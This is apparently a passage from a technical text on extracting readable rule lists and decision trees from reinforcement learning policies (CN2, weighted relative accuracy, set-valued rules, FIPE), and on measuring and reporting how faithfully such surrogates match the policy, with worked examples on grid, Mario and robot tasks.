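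A neural network does not store its priorities as numbers that a researcher can read. When a researcher fits an ordered list of rules to the network's observation-action pairs, the fitting procedure chooses the order, and it may do so for reasons unrelated to the network's own priorities.

### How CN2 builds a list

Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, introduced a method that later researchers adapted to reinforcement learning. CN2 is an example of separate-and-conquer learning, which finds one good rule, sets aside the records it covers, and starts again on the rest. Applied to a policy's records, it works as follows:

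1. Start with all the records and an empty list.
2. Search for a condition that covers many records with one action and few with any other.
3. Add a rule to the end of the list that gives the most common action among the covered records.
4. Remove every record the condition covers, including those where the rule gives the wrong action.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no records are left or the search finds no good condition.
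6. End the list with a default rule that gives the most common action in the full set of records.

The search in step 2 starts from an empty condition, which covers everything, and adds one test at a time. At each stage CN2 keeps only a fixed number of the best conditions and tries to extend each one, a procedure called beam search. If that number is one, CN2 grows a single branch of a decision tree.

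CN2 also needs a score for comparing rules. Accuracy alone favours narrow rules, since a condition that covers a single record is always 100% accurate. Clark and Boswell's *Rule Induction with CN2* gives the example of a rule that is right on 1,000 records and wrong on one. It is less accurate than a rule that is right on all five records it covers, but it should rank higher. The original CN2 used entropy, a measure of how mixed the covered records are, and had the same problem despite a test that screened out rules likely to be due to chance.

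Weighted relative accuracy, or WRA, deals with this by rewarding coverage directly:

```
WRA = (p + q)/(P + Q) × [ p/(p + q) - P/(P + Q) ]
```

Here p is the number of covered records that have the rule's action, and q is the number that don't. P and Q are the same counts for all remaining records. The first factor is the share of remaining records the rule covers. The bracket is how much more common the action is among the covered records than among all remaining records. A rule that covers everything scores zero because it is no better than always giving the same action.

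The 100 records used earlier to grow a decision tree can show how the score works. In 60 of them the policy moves towards the coin, and in 40 it moves away from the ghost. A ghost is near if it is within two squares.

| Candidate rule | Records covered | Correct | WRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost near: step away | 45 | 38 | 0.200 |
| Ghost not near: step towards the coin | 55 | 53 | 0.200 |
| Ghost near, coin not adjacent: step away | 38 | 37 | 0.218 |
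| Ghost near, coin adjacent: step towards the coin | 7 | 6 | 0.018 |

The first candidate scores 0.45 × (38/45 - 0.40) = 0.200. The second has the same score because, with two actions, a rule and its mirror image always tie. The score therefore doesn't determine whether the list should open with the ghost rule or the coin rule.

The third candidate has the highest score, so CN2 puts it first and removes its 38 records. Of the remaining 62, the policy moves towards the coin in 59, and the default rule can cover them all. The result is list A below. List B is a different list that makes the same predictions:

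```
LIST A                                   LIST B

1. Ghost near, coin not adjacent:        1. Coin adjacent: step towards it.
   step away.                            2. Ghost near: step away.
2. Otherwise: step towards the coin.     3. Otherwise: step towards the coin.
```

Both lists match 96 of the 100 records, as did the tree with a second level. Both describe a policy that flees from a nearby ghost unless it can take the coin on its next move. But someone who took the first rule as the policy's top priority would conclude that this priority is safety if they read list A, and the coin if they read list B.

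In step 4, CN2 removes every record that meets the first rule's condition before it looks for the second rule. The second rule is therefore fitted without any states where both conditions hold, and its condition implicitly includes "and rule 1 doesn't apply". Clark and Boswell illustrate this with a list that classifies anything with feathers as a bird and then anything with two legs as a human. The second rule is wrong if read alone, because birds also have two legs. The further down the list a rule is, the more rules a reader has to keep in mind to understand it. Some researchers avoid this by fitting rules without an order, as in *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (2022).

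WRA makes lists much shorter but somewhat less accurate. *Predictive Performance of Weighted Relative Accuracy* (Todorovski, Flach and Lavrač, 2000) compared it with ordinary accuracy as CN2's score on 23 classification datasets. Ordered lists shrank from an average of 33 rules to fewer than five, while the average error rose from 15.1% to 20.1%. The worst result was on a soybean disease dataset with 19 classes, where the error rose from 9.4% to 49.3%. The lists for that dataset had six rules, so even with a default they could name at most seven diseases.

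A policy's rare actions can disappear from a list in the same way. If an action makes up 1% of the records, even a perfect rule for it has a WRA of only 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. A broad rule that is often wrong can easily score higher, although the rare action may be the one that keeps the agent alive.

### When several actions are equally good

CN2 requires one action per record. But a policy may give two actions similar probabilities, and then the logged action depends partly on chance. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) changes CN2 so that a record can hold a set of acceptable actions. An action belongs to the set if its probability is at least 90% of the top action's probability. For example, if the probabilities are 0.40 for right, 0.37 for up, 0.15 for left and 0.08 for down, the cutoff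 is 0.36 and the set is {right, up}. If up had 0.35, the set would contain only right.

This change would upset the WRA formula, which assumes that each record either has the rule's action or doesn't. Take ten records with the set {right, up} and a rule that gives right. Each record counts in favour of the rule because its set includes right, and against it because its set also includes up. The sum p + q is then 20, although there are only ten records, and the rule seems to be right half the time. Coppens and colleagues therefore replace both sums with the number of distinct records:

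```
WRA for sets = e/E × (p/e - P/E)
```

Here e is the number of records the rule covers and E is the number that remain. A record counts towards p or P if its set includes the rule's action. All ten records now count as correct, and the fitting procedure can choose whichever tied action gives the simplest list.

Coppens and colleagues illustrate the effect with a 20-by-20 grid. The agent can start in any square and has to reach the top right corner. It loses 1 point for each step and 10 for entering one of a few muddy squares near the centre. If we ignore the mud, up and right are equally good in 361 of the 399 squares outside the goal. The exceptions are in the top row, where only right is best, and the rightmost column, where only up is best.

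With ordinary CN2, the researchers had to pick one of the tied actions at random for each record. The resulting list divided the grid into several regions, some where the agent goes up and others where it goes right. The set-valued version needed only two rules:

```
1. Not in the rightmost column: go right.
2. In the rightmost column: go up.
```

An agent that follows this list walks to the right-hand border and then up to the goal. The choice of that border came from the fitting, since the trained policy was indifferent between going right and going up on most of the grid. The list therefore doesn't show that the policy prefers going right or plans to reach the border first. "Go up to the top row, then right" would fit just as well. Without the mud, the opening rule of either list covers 380 of the 399 squares and is correct in all of them, so both score 380/399 × (1 - 380/399), or about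 0.045. Coppens and colleagues describe walking to either border first as an acceptable summary of the policy.

The numbering of the two rules does not express a priority either. Their conditions never overlap, because one applies only in the rightmost column and the other only outside it, so swapping the rules would change nothing.

How well this list matches the policy depends on how ties are counted. Suppose the policy chooses between up and right with equal probability in every tied square, and we log one move per square, again ignoring the mud. The list would match about half of the moves in the 361 tied squares and all of the other 38, for an expected fidelity of about 55%. If either move counts as a match in a tied square, fidelity is 100%. Both figures are valid, so a reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

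Treating tied actions as interchangeable can also hide a regularity. A policy may rate up and right equally but always go up because its code breaks ties in a fixed order, as in the four-square grid that Kohler and colleagues studied. A set-valued record doesn't show which action the agent chose, so the fitted list may give right in hundreds of squares where the policy always goes up. Someone who wants to predict the agent's next move should keep the logged actions as well as the sets.

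The 90% cutoff suits the Mario agent that Coppens and colleagues trained because its training algorithm gives nearly equal probabilities to actions of similar quality, but other algorithms may not. The researchers also suggest applying the cutoff directly to action values. This fails if the values are negative, as they are in the muddy grid. If the best action is worth -10, the cutoff is -9, and even the best action falls short of it. Converting the values to probabilities first, another of their suggestions, avoids the problem.

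A fixed cutoff also treats all actions below it alike, whether they are slightly worse or disastrous. *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias* (2011) describes a learner that needs no cutoff. Each record holds an estimated value for every action, and the learner searches for a decision list whose chosen actions have a high total value. Choosing a slightly worse action lowers the total a little, while choosing a disastrous one lowers it a lot. Like VIPER's weighting, this favours lists that perform well over lists that reproduce the policy's usual actions.

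### Ten rules for Mario

Coppens and colleagues' main experiment uses a modified level of a Mario benchmark, in which the agent should collect red coins and avoid green and blue ones. At each step, it presses one of five buttons or none. The network receives the contents of a 10-by-10 grid around Mario. Each square can hold 24 different things, so there are 2,400 inputs.

The researchers recorded 50 episodes and converted the action probabilities into sets. They tried several settings for the rule learner and published the list they found easiest to interpret. For this list, they limited the features to the upper right quarter of the field, which is the part ahead of Mario, and excluded tests for the absence of a particular object. A rule could have up to five tests and had to cover at least 20 records. The pairs of numbers are positions relative to Mario:

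```
 1. (1,5), (0,5) and (0,1) empty:          jump
 2. Brick at (1,5), red coin at (1,0):     right
 3. Brick at (1,5), red coin at (2,4):     right
 4. (4,2) and (0,4) empty:                 jump
 5. (4,5) and (3,3) empty:                 jump
 6. Brick at (3,5):                        jump
 7. Brick at (2,2):                        jump
 8. (0,2) and (0,1) empty:                 right
 9. (0,5) empty:                           jump
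10. Otherwise:                             jump
```

Seven of the ten rules give the same action, and much of the order is irrelevant. Rule 9 is redundant, because any state that reaches it will lead to a jump whether or not (0,5) is empty. Rules 4 to 7 could be in any order among themselves, and so could rules 2 and 3. Rule 1 could come fourth, because it requires (1,5) to be empty while rules 2 and 3 require a brick there, so it never conflicts with them. The order matters only in whether the red-coin rules come before the jumps in rules 4 to 7, and whether rule 8 comes after the jumps above it.

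The conditions are also hard to interpret. Coppens and colleagues read rule 2 as moving right when there is a red coin in front of Mario, but the rule also requires a brick at (1,5), and it's unclear why the brick should matter. It may simply be common where the network moves right. *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming* (Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues, 2024) fits if-then programs to a maze-running agent and warns that short programs can easily point to squares that played no part in the agent's decision.

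An agent that follows the ten rules can't finish the level, because it jumps too much and Mario has to move right to win. Coppens and colleagues note that jumping is the best action more often than any other. The treatment of ties may have added to the problem. An action's value is the expected return from taking it once and then following the policy. Suppose the agent in the ghost-and-coin game is between a wall on its left and a coin on its right, the ghost is far away, and γ is 0.99. Going right is worth 1, and walking into the wall is worth 0.99 because it wastes one move, so a 90% cutoff on action values would count the two as equally good. But an agent that walks into the wall every time never gets the coin. Similarly, jumping in Mario may be nearly as good as moving right at any given moment, as long as the agent moves right soon afterwards.

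### Refining the list

To make the rules playable, Coppens and colleagues add a second phase:

1. Let the network play an episode.
2. At each step, work out which rule in the list applies and what action it gives.
3. If the network's action is different, add the state and the network's action to a training set for that rule.
4. At the end of the episode, balance each training set with earlier records that the rule got right.
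5. Run CN2 again on each set, starting the search from the rule's existing condition instead of an empty one.

The new rules are more specific versions of the old ones, and the researchers present them as a hierarchy in which the original rules summarize the policy and the refinements add detail. In the muddy grid, the refinement replaced "go right" with six rules, the last of which is "go right" itself as a fallback. The exceptions before it take the agent around the mud and restore the best possible performance. The original short list was a fair summary of that policy, since it left out only what happens near a few squares.

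The Mario refinements can change the action that the original rule gives. Rule 4 of the original list gives "jump" if (4,2) and (0,4) are empty. One of its refinements keeps those two tests, adds five more, and gives "right". The added tests require (0,3) to be empty, (2,5) not to be a brick, and (1,2) not to be a red coin, a blue coin or an impassable border. Four of the five only rule something out, so the refinement might apply to a large part of the states that rule 4 covers. If it does, "jump" is a poor summary of what the network does in those states. Checking this would require counting how many of rule 4's records each refinement covers.

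The researchers had the refined list and the network each play 50 episodes. Their rewards were similar, with largely overlapping box plots, and both did much better than the score of 100 that the researchers give for a bad agent. The researchers conclude that the rules are intuitive explanations of a policy that performs well. The comparison supports the claim that the refined list plays about as well as the network, but it tested that list and not the ten readable rules. The researchers also don't report how many rules the refined list has or how often it agrees with the network.

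The refinement also differs from DAgger in that it never records what the network would do in states that only the list's mistakes lead to. This is because the network plays the game in the steps above and the rules only make predictions, although Coppens and colleagues describe the refinement as driven by how the rules perform in the game. The refined list still did well on this one level.

### Testing a claimed priority

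To test whether a policy puts one rule above another, we need to look at conflict states. In the original list for the ghost-and-coin game, rule 1 is to step away from a ghost within two squares, and rule 2 is to step towards a visible coin.

Suppose we have 10,000 held-back records of a policy. In 400 of them, the ghost is within two squares and the coin is visible. In 340 of those, the move away from the ghost is also the move towards the coin, so these records fit either order of the rules. The rules disagree in the other 60, where the policy steps away from the ghost 51 times and towards the coin 9 times.

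Swapping rules 1 and 2 affects only these 60 records. The original order matches 51 of them and the swapped order matches 9, a difference of 42 records, or 0.42 percentage points of overall fidelity. If the original list has a fidelity of 95.00%, the swapped list has 94.58%, and both round to 95%. High overall fidelity is therefore almost no evidence that the order is right. A learning algorithm that maximises fidelity would accept the wrong order if that let it match 43 more records elsewhere.

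In the conflict states themselves, the difference is large. The original order is right in 85% of them and the swapped order in 15%. With only 60 records, though, the figure of 85% is uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a proportion from a small sample, gives a range. With n = 60 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

```
centre     = (0.85 + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                    = 0.829
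half-width = z × √(0.85 × 0.15/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)     = 0.090
```

The policy's true rate of fleeing in such states is therefore probably between about 74% and 92%. Even the lower end is well above half, so the records support putting the ghost rule first as a description of what the policy usually does, but not of what it always does.

This calculation assumes that the 60 states are independent, which they may not be. If the ghost follows the agent closely for several moves, one chase can produce five nearly identical conflict states. If the 60 records came from 12 such chases, and each chase provided only as much information as a single record, the effective sample size would be about 12, and the same formula would give a range of roughly 57% to 96%. A paper that claims a priority should therefore report the number of episodes as well as the number of conflict states. With enough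 episodes, the researcher can also estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole episodes instead of single records.

The nine exceptions could have several causes. The policy may sample its moves from its action probabilities and give the coin about a 15% chance in every conflict state. Or the two moves may be nearly tied in those nine states, which would mean the policy is indifferent there rather than preferring the coin. Reading the network's action probabilities in each state can tell these cases apart.

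The exceptions may also follow a pattern that neither order captures. If the coin is on an adjacent square in all nine exceptions and in none of the other 51 states, the policy probably takes the coin whenever it can reach it in one move. The fix is then to add a rule for adjacent coins above the ghost rule, as in list B, instead of swapping the two rules. Testing the new rule requires new episodes, because the nine records that suggested it can't also confirm it.

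The same method would answer the two open questions about the Mario list. For example, rules 2 and 6 conflict when there are bricks at (1,5) and (3,5) and a red coin at (1,0). One would collect such states, leave out those where the network rates jumping and moving right about equally, and count how often it chooses each action in the rest.

If the log has too few conflict states, the experimenter can construct more and query the policy in them. Both conditions hold in 21,244 of the 112,896 possible arrangements of the ghost-and-coin game, or almost 19%, compared with 4% of the records in the example. Querying the policy in all 21,244 gives an exact count of how often it follows each rule, but the count gives positions the policy never reaches the same weight as those it meets in every game. The experimenter should therefore report the policy's behavior in the conflicts it meets during play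 separately from its behavior in the constructed ones.

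## Measuring how closely the rules match the policy

So far, fidelity has meant the share of held-back records on which a surrogate gives the policy's action. This figure is easy to compute, but it can be high for reasons that have little to do with the rules. Suppose a policy steers a robot through corridors with two actions, going forward and turning. In 1,000 held-back records, it goes forward 800 times and turns 200 times. Tree A, fitted to other episodes, matches 760 of the forward moves and 120 of the turns:

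```
                   Tree A: forward   Tree A: turn    Total
Policy: forward          760              40           800
Policy: turn              80             120           200
Total                    840             160         1,000
```

The agreement is (760 + 120)/1,000, or 88%. This is how often the tree would correctly predict the policy's action at a step picked at random from its play. A surrogate that ignores the observation and always goes forward gets 80%, so Tree A's questions add only eight percentage points out of a possible 20.

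The baseline reaches 100% when a policy always chooses the same action. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, recorded 173,506 steps of a network playing the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, and the network chose the same action at every step. Any surrogate can trivially match such a policy, so the researchers treat the result as uninformative.

Some papers also use "fidelity" to mean how well an explanation identifies the inputs that matter. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test in which researchers remove the pixels or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. A larger fall means higher fidelity. Scores from this test are therefore not comparable with rates of agreement.

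### Giving each action its own score

Recall for an action is how often the surrogate predicts that action when the policy takes it. Tree A's recall is 760/800 = 95% for going forward and 120/200 = 60% for turning. The tree therefore misses four in ten of the policy's turns, even though it matches 88% of the policy's actions overall.

Recall for a single action can mislead, since a surrogate that always turns has 100% recall on turns. It helps to report precision too, the share of the surrogate's turns where the policy also turned. For tree A, this is 120/160, or 75%. Both figures are unreliable for rare actions. If the log contained only ten turns, a single record would change the recall by ten points.

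Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls, here (95% + 60%)/2 = 77.5%. It is the accuracy the surrogate would have if all actions were equally common. A surrogate that always gives the same action scores 1/K when there are K actions, or 50% when there are two, so common actions no longer inflate the score.

Balanced accuracy counts a rare action as much as a common one, so it can favor a tree that makes more errors. Suppose tree B matches only 640 of the 800 forward moves but 190 of the 200 turns. Its balanced accuracy is 87.5%, ten points above tree A's, although it makes 170 errors to tree A's 120. Someone who read tree B would learn about nearly every situation in which the policy turns, but almost half of the tree's 350 turns come at points where the policy went straight on.

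Cohen's kappa compares the agreement with the level expected by chance. To find that level, we multiply the policy's share of each action by the surrogate's share and add up the results:

```
chance = 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16            = 0.704
kappa  = (agreement - chance) / (1 - chance)
       = (0.88 - 0.704) / (1 - 0.704)         = 0.59
```

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for any surrogate that always gives the same action. It answers the question of how far the surrogate gets from chance agreement towards perfect agreement, but it doesn't show which errors remain. Trees A and B have the same kappa to two decimal places, even though one misses turns and the other invents them:

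| Measure | Always forward | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 80% | 88% | 83% |
| Recall, forward | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Recall, turn | 0% | 60% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Kappa also depends on how common the actions are. Suppose tree A keeps its recalls of 95% for going forward and 60% for turning in a building with longer corridors, where the policy turns only 40 times in 1,000 steps. Agreement rises to 93.6%, but kappa falls to 0.40, and a rule that always goes forward would agree 96% of the time. Kappas from different games are therefore hard to compare.

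### Deciding which disagreements matter

All the measures above count a mismatch even if the policy was close to choosing the surrogate's action. Top-k agreement is more lenient and counts a match if the surrogate's action is among the k actions that the policy rates highest.

Top-k agreement can easily overstate how closely a surrogate matches the policy. With only two actions, every surrogate has a top-2 agreement of 100%. Splitting a single "turn" action into left and right may not fix this. If going forward is the policy's second choice whenever it turns, a surrogate that always goes forward still scores 100%.

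*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) reports top-k agreement for a tree with 100 leaves. The tree was fitted to a network that prevents overloads in a simulated power grid by changing how lines and other equipment connect at the substations. It gave the network's top action in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. There are 219 possible actions, but the network used two of them far more than the rest, and a single leaf of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples. A surrogate that always gave that leaf's action might also have high top-3 agreement, so a reader needs its score for comparison.

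Top-k agreement also doesn't account for how far apart the policy's ratings are. The policy's third choice counts as a match whether its probability is 0.30 or 0.001. Agreement that accepts ties avoids this by counting a match only if the policy's rating for the surrogate's action is within a stated tolerance of its highest rating.

Suppose that the policy's action choices are nearly tied in 100 of the 200 records where the robot turns and in none of the others, and that 60 of tree A's 80 missed turns are among those 100. Accepting ties raises tree A's agreement from 88% to 94%, but it also raises the baseline from 80% to 90%, so tree A's lead shrinks from eight points to four. Leaving the ties out is often more informative. Tree A matches 80 of the 100 turns that were not ties, so its recall there is 80% instead of 60%.

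The result depends on the tolerance, and a wide enough tolerance gives every surrogate a score of 100%. Accepting ties can also hide which of the tied actions a policy usually chooses, as in the muddy grid.

Agreement can also take account of what a mistake would cost. VIPER's weight for a state, V(s) minus the lowest Q(s,a), can be used to score a surrogate as well as to fit one:

```
weighted agreement = total weight of matched records / total weight of all records
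```

Suppose a missed turn reduces the robot's reward by 1 and an unnecessary turn reduces it by 0.1. The 1,000 records then have a total weight of 800 × 0.1 + 200 × 1 = 280. Tree A matches records with a weight of 76 + 120 = 196, or 70%. Tree B matches 64 + 190 = 254, or 91%, and always going forward matches 29%. This measure is the share of the reward at stake that depends on choices the surrogate gets right, and tree B clearly does better on it.

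A few records can dominate this score. If one had a weight of 100, matching it would count for more than matching all 800 forward moves. The score also relies on the network's action values, which may be wrong. Once the tree is fitted, the experimenter knows which action it gives and can use the actual loss, V(s) - Q(s,a), instead of the largest possible loss.

Weighted scores from a log also don't measure how much return the surrogate loses. Bastani and colleagues proved a link between the two, but their proof covers the states that the surrogate itself visits. A log of the policy's play may contain none of the states where the surrogate does worst.

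### How errors accumulate over an episode

A surrogate that agrees with the policy on 95% of steps will still deviate from it at least once in most episodes. If errors are independent and an episode lasts 40 steps, only 0.95^40, or about 13%, of episodes will contain no deviation. Per-step agreement would have to be about 98.3% for half of the episodes to contain no deviation. At tree A's 88% agreement, only about 0.6% of episodes would contain none.

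Errors are rarely independent, though. If all the disagreements fell in one episode out of 20, the surrogate would still agree on 95% of steps, but 95% of episodes would contain no deviation. An experimenter can avoid assuming independence by holding back whole episodes and counting those in which the surrogate matches the policy at every step. If the policy always takes its top action, this count also estimates how often the surrogate would finish an episode without deviating when it plays by itself, because the two are in the same states until the first deviation.

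Ross and colleagues state two bounds on the damage that deviations can do. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the rate at which the surrogate's action differs from the policy's:

```
ε measured on the states the policy visits:      extra cost ≤ T² × ε
ε measured on the states the surrogate visits:   extra cost ≤ u × T × ε
```

The first bound is T²ε, because the chance of deviating at some point in an episode is at most Tε and a deviation can add at most T to the episode's cost. Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems the extra cost grows quadratically in T.

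In the second bound, u is the most reward that a single wrong action could lose if the policy took over immediately afterwards. If the policy can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only linearly with T. But if a single mistake can lose all later reward, for example by letting a pole fall over, u can be as large as T, which makes the second bound quadratic too.

With T = 40 and ε = 0.05, the first bound is 80. An episode's total cost can't exceed 40, so 95% agreement on the policy's states guarantees nothing. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 4, agreement would have to be 99.75%. The second bound is much lower if mistakes are easy to recover from. With u = 3, it is 6. But the experimenter can't use the 95% from an ordinary log in this bound, because it requires agreement on the states that the surrogate reaches. DAgger collects labels in those states for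 this reason. Bastani and colleagues derive a related bound that weights each error by the cost it could add. It stays linear in T if the surrogate is accurate in the critical states, where a mistake could add a large cost.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that fitting to a fixed log can do better than the quadratic bound. For a given number of recorded episodes, their bound on the lost return grows only linearly with T. They analyse surrogates that output probabilities and are fitted with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving the logged action a low probability. The bound applies to policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and it assumes that some surrogate of the permitted kind reproduces the policy exactly.

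A tree with 16 leaves will rarely meet that last assumption if the policy is a neural network. The result also doesn't replace the first of Ross and colleagues' bounds, which Foster and colleagues describe as tight even for environments with three states. So a reader who knows only how often the tree and the policy agree on the policy's own states can't assume that the damage will be smaller than T²ε.

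### Why agreement and return can diverge

A closed-loop test directly measures how well a surrogate performs by letting it choose every action and comparing its return with the policy's. Suppose the 1,000 robot records come from 25 episodes of 40 steps, each with eight turns. Missing a turn ends the episode in a collision, while an unnecessary turn only wastes a little time. If the misses are independent and each tree's recall stays the same in the states it reaches, tree A completes about 2% of its episodes (0.6^8) and tree B about 66% (0.95^8).

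Tree A agrees with the policy more often than Tree B but plays far worse, because its errors occur where they do the most harm. Most of Tree B's errors are harmless. Qian and colleagues found a similar reversal between two surrogates for LunarLander and concluded that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one.

That ranking suits someone who wants to replace the network, but *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that performance alone doesn't show how well a surrogate matches or explains the network. Where the state space is small enough to divide into cells, the paper also compares the expected return from each state under the network and under the surrogate. This is a stricter test than comparing average returns, because a surrogate can do better than the network from some starting states and worse from others and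 still have the same average.

A surrogate that reliably earns a higher return than the policy must choose different actions in some states, and those actions must be better on balance. Suppose the robot's policy gets stuck at one unusual corner in 10% of episodes. A small tree may have no leaf for that corner, treat it like any other, and get through every time. The tree would earn a higher return than the policy, but it wouldn't show a reader that the policy gets stuck. A tree that also got stuck there would describe the policy better, despite its lower return.

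A higher return than the policy's is therefore evidence that a surrogate describes the policy poorly, just as a lower return is. But some of the difference may come from how actions are chosen during the test. A network that samples from its action probabilities will sometimes make a poor move that a tree would avoid by always giving the most probable action. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest this is one reason their tree outscored their network. Testing the network with its most probable action too would show how much of the tree's advantage remains.

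Even a comparison of returns can mislead if it is given as a percentage. On the pendulum task, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* reports an average return of -174 for the network and -207 for the tree. The tree did worse, but its return is 119% of the network's because both are negative. Kohler and colleagues avoided this problem when comparing simpler policies by rescaling returns so that a random player scores 0 and the original network scores 1. On that scale, a tree that does worse than the network scores below 1, as long as the network beats random play.

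### Adding fidelity to the objective

Weighting records by cost, as VIPER does, can give up fidelity for return. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, criticise VIPER for steering the tree towards high return without explicitly measuring its similarity to the network. Their alternative, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for dissimilarity from the return:

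```
score = U - η × (π(a|s) - π̃(a|s))²
```

U is the discounted return from the current step onwards. π(a|s) and π̃(a|s) are the probabilities that the network and the surrogate tree assign to action a in state s. The coefficient η sets the weight of fidelity relative to return. If the network assigns probability 0.9 to an action and the tree assigns it 0, the penalty is 0.81η.

To see what η does, suppose one tree has a return of 10.0 and an average squared difference from the network of 0.30, while another has a return of 9.8 and a difference of 0.05. For simplicity, we subtract the average penalty, η times this difference, only once. With η = 1, the scores are 9.70 and 9.75, so the more faithful tree scores higher. With η = 0.5, they are 9.85 and 9.775, so the tree with the higher return does.

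In practice, FIPE uses an approximation. The network and the current tree share control while the program collects records, much as in DAgger. The program then fits a new tree and keeps it if it scores higher than the old one, with the penalty included. It also keeps a ranked library of up to ten trees. After each round, it tests them in a few games, moves a tree up if it beats the one above it, and drops the lowest-ranked tree when the library is full.

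Liu and colleagues tested FIPE on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, averaging over ten runs for each method. "Agreement" in this table is the share of steps on which the surrogate predicted the network's action:

| Method | Agreement, 3 against 3 | Wins, 3 against 3 | Agreement, 8 against 8 | Wins, 8 against 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
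| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the smaller battles, FIPE's trees agreed with the network much more often than the other trees and also won more. In the larger ones, their agreement was only 2.4 points higher than DAgger's. The last row shows a surrogate that uses a support vector machine instead of a tree, a classifier that is usually harder to read than a small tree. In the larger battles, all four surrogates agreed with the network on between 76% and 80% of steps, but their win rates ranged from 0.7% to 78.8%, so agreement in that range is almost no use for predicting how well a surrogate will fight.

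FIPE doesn't fully remove the conflict between the two aims, because return is still part of the score. If η is low, a tree can score higher by departing from the network wherever that increases return. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty doesn't reduce return in the long run because, with enough data, the surrogate converges on the network and the penalty goes to zero. This requires the surrogate to be able to represent the network, and they name the limited capacity of interpretable models as a cause of inconsistent explanations. They also propose an overall measure that averages agreement with normalised reward. A surrogate with 60% agreement and full reward would get the same 0.8 as one with full agreement and 60% of the reward, although only the second describes the policy accurately.

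### What a report of fidelity should state

A fidelity figure applies only to the kind of states in the test set, so a paper should report where those states came from and how many episodes they cover. Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded only states in which at least one power line was above 85% of its limit, so their 78.3% fidelity measures how well the tree predicts the network's choices when the grid is under stress. If the test also includes states reached while the surrogate was choosing the actions, those need a separate figure, because combining the two sets would hide a drop in agreement after the surrogate first deviates from the policy.

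The paper should report, alongside the agreement, the score from always predicting the most common action on the same records. The score of a tree with a single question is also useful. If one question about the robot's surroundings gave 87%, the other questions in tree A would add only one point.

A paper should break down its results by action, preferably in a table of counts like the one for tree A. Readers can then calculate the recalls, precision, balanced accuracy and kappa, whichever measure the paper reports. Top-k, tie-accepting and cost-weighted scores need more than the counts, so a paper that uses them should also state k, the tolerance or the weights.

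A large enough tree can match almost any policy, so a fidelity report should include the size of the tree that was scored. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* measures fidelity on 20,000 held-out pairs and gives the size of the trees at each depth, with about 4,200 internal nodes per agent at depth 20. Qian and colleagues print trees cut to a depth of three so that people can read them, but their fidelity and return figures are for the full trees, so the printed rules may not match the network as closely.

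Node counts can't be used to compare a tree with another kind of surrogate, so Kohler and colleagues rewrite each surrogate as a plain program without loops or hidden operations. They use the program's length in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it, and its running time per decision as a proxy for the effort of following one choice.

Finally, the paper should report how much the results vary between random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements in training and fitting. Refitting the tree to new records of the same network shows how stable the description of that network is. Training new networks and fitting a tree to each shows whether the method works in general, so the two kinds of variation need separate figures. Kohler and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, with a 95% interval from repeated resampling.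 This keeps a few failed runs from dominating the average, but a reader who has only one tree also needs to know how often runs fail.

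## How close published reconstructions come, and at what size

Published reconstructions range from six short rules to trees with thousands of leaves. Few of the papers give every figure needed to judge them, but readers can sometimes work out the missing ones.

### Six rules for a lava grid

An early attempt from 2022 is small enough to check in this way. In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, James McCarthy and colleagues trained a network to cross a 5-by-5 grid. At each step, the agent moves forward or turns left or right. Reaching the goal earns up to 1.9, depending on how direct the route was, and stepping into lava ends the episode with a reward of -1. On average, three versions of the network, trained with different random seeds, reached the goal in 97% of test episodes and earned 1.83.

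Each network played 500 new grids, and the researchers pooled the records from all 1,500 episodes. The networks received an image of the whole grid, but the rules could use only the contents of six squares in front of the agent, each of which was lava, wall, goal or empty. One set of rules predicted whether the agent would turn or go forward, and a second predicted the direction of a turn. The rules had no order, so the first set predicted a turn if any of its conditions held.

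| Prediction | Condition | Agent did this |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | Lava ahead | 99% |
| Turn | Wall ahead | 58% |
| Turn right, not left | Wall on the left | 88% |
| Turn right, not left | Goal on the right | 100% |
| Turn right, not left | Lava ahead and ahead to the right | 85% |
| Turn right, not left | Lava ahead, empty ahead to the right and on the left | 69% |

The first set is correct on 80% of records and has an F1 score of 62%. F1 combines precision and recall, and it depends only on the errors and on the hits, which here are the turns that the rules predict correctly:

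```
F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors)
0.62 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + 0.20),  so hits = 0.163
```

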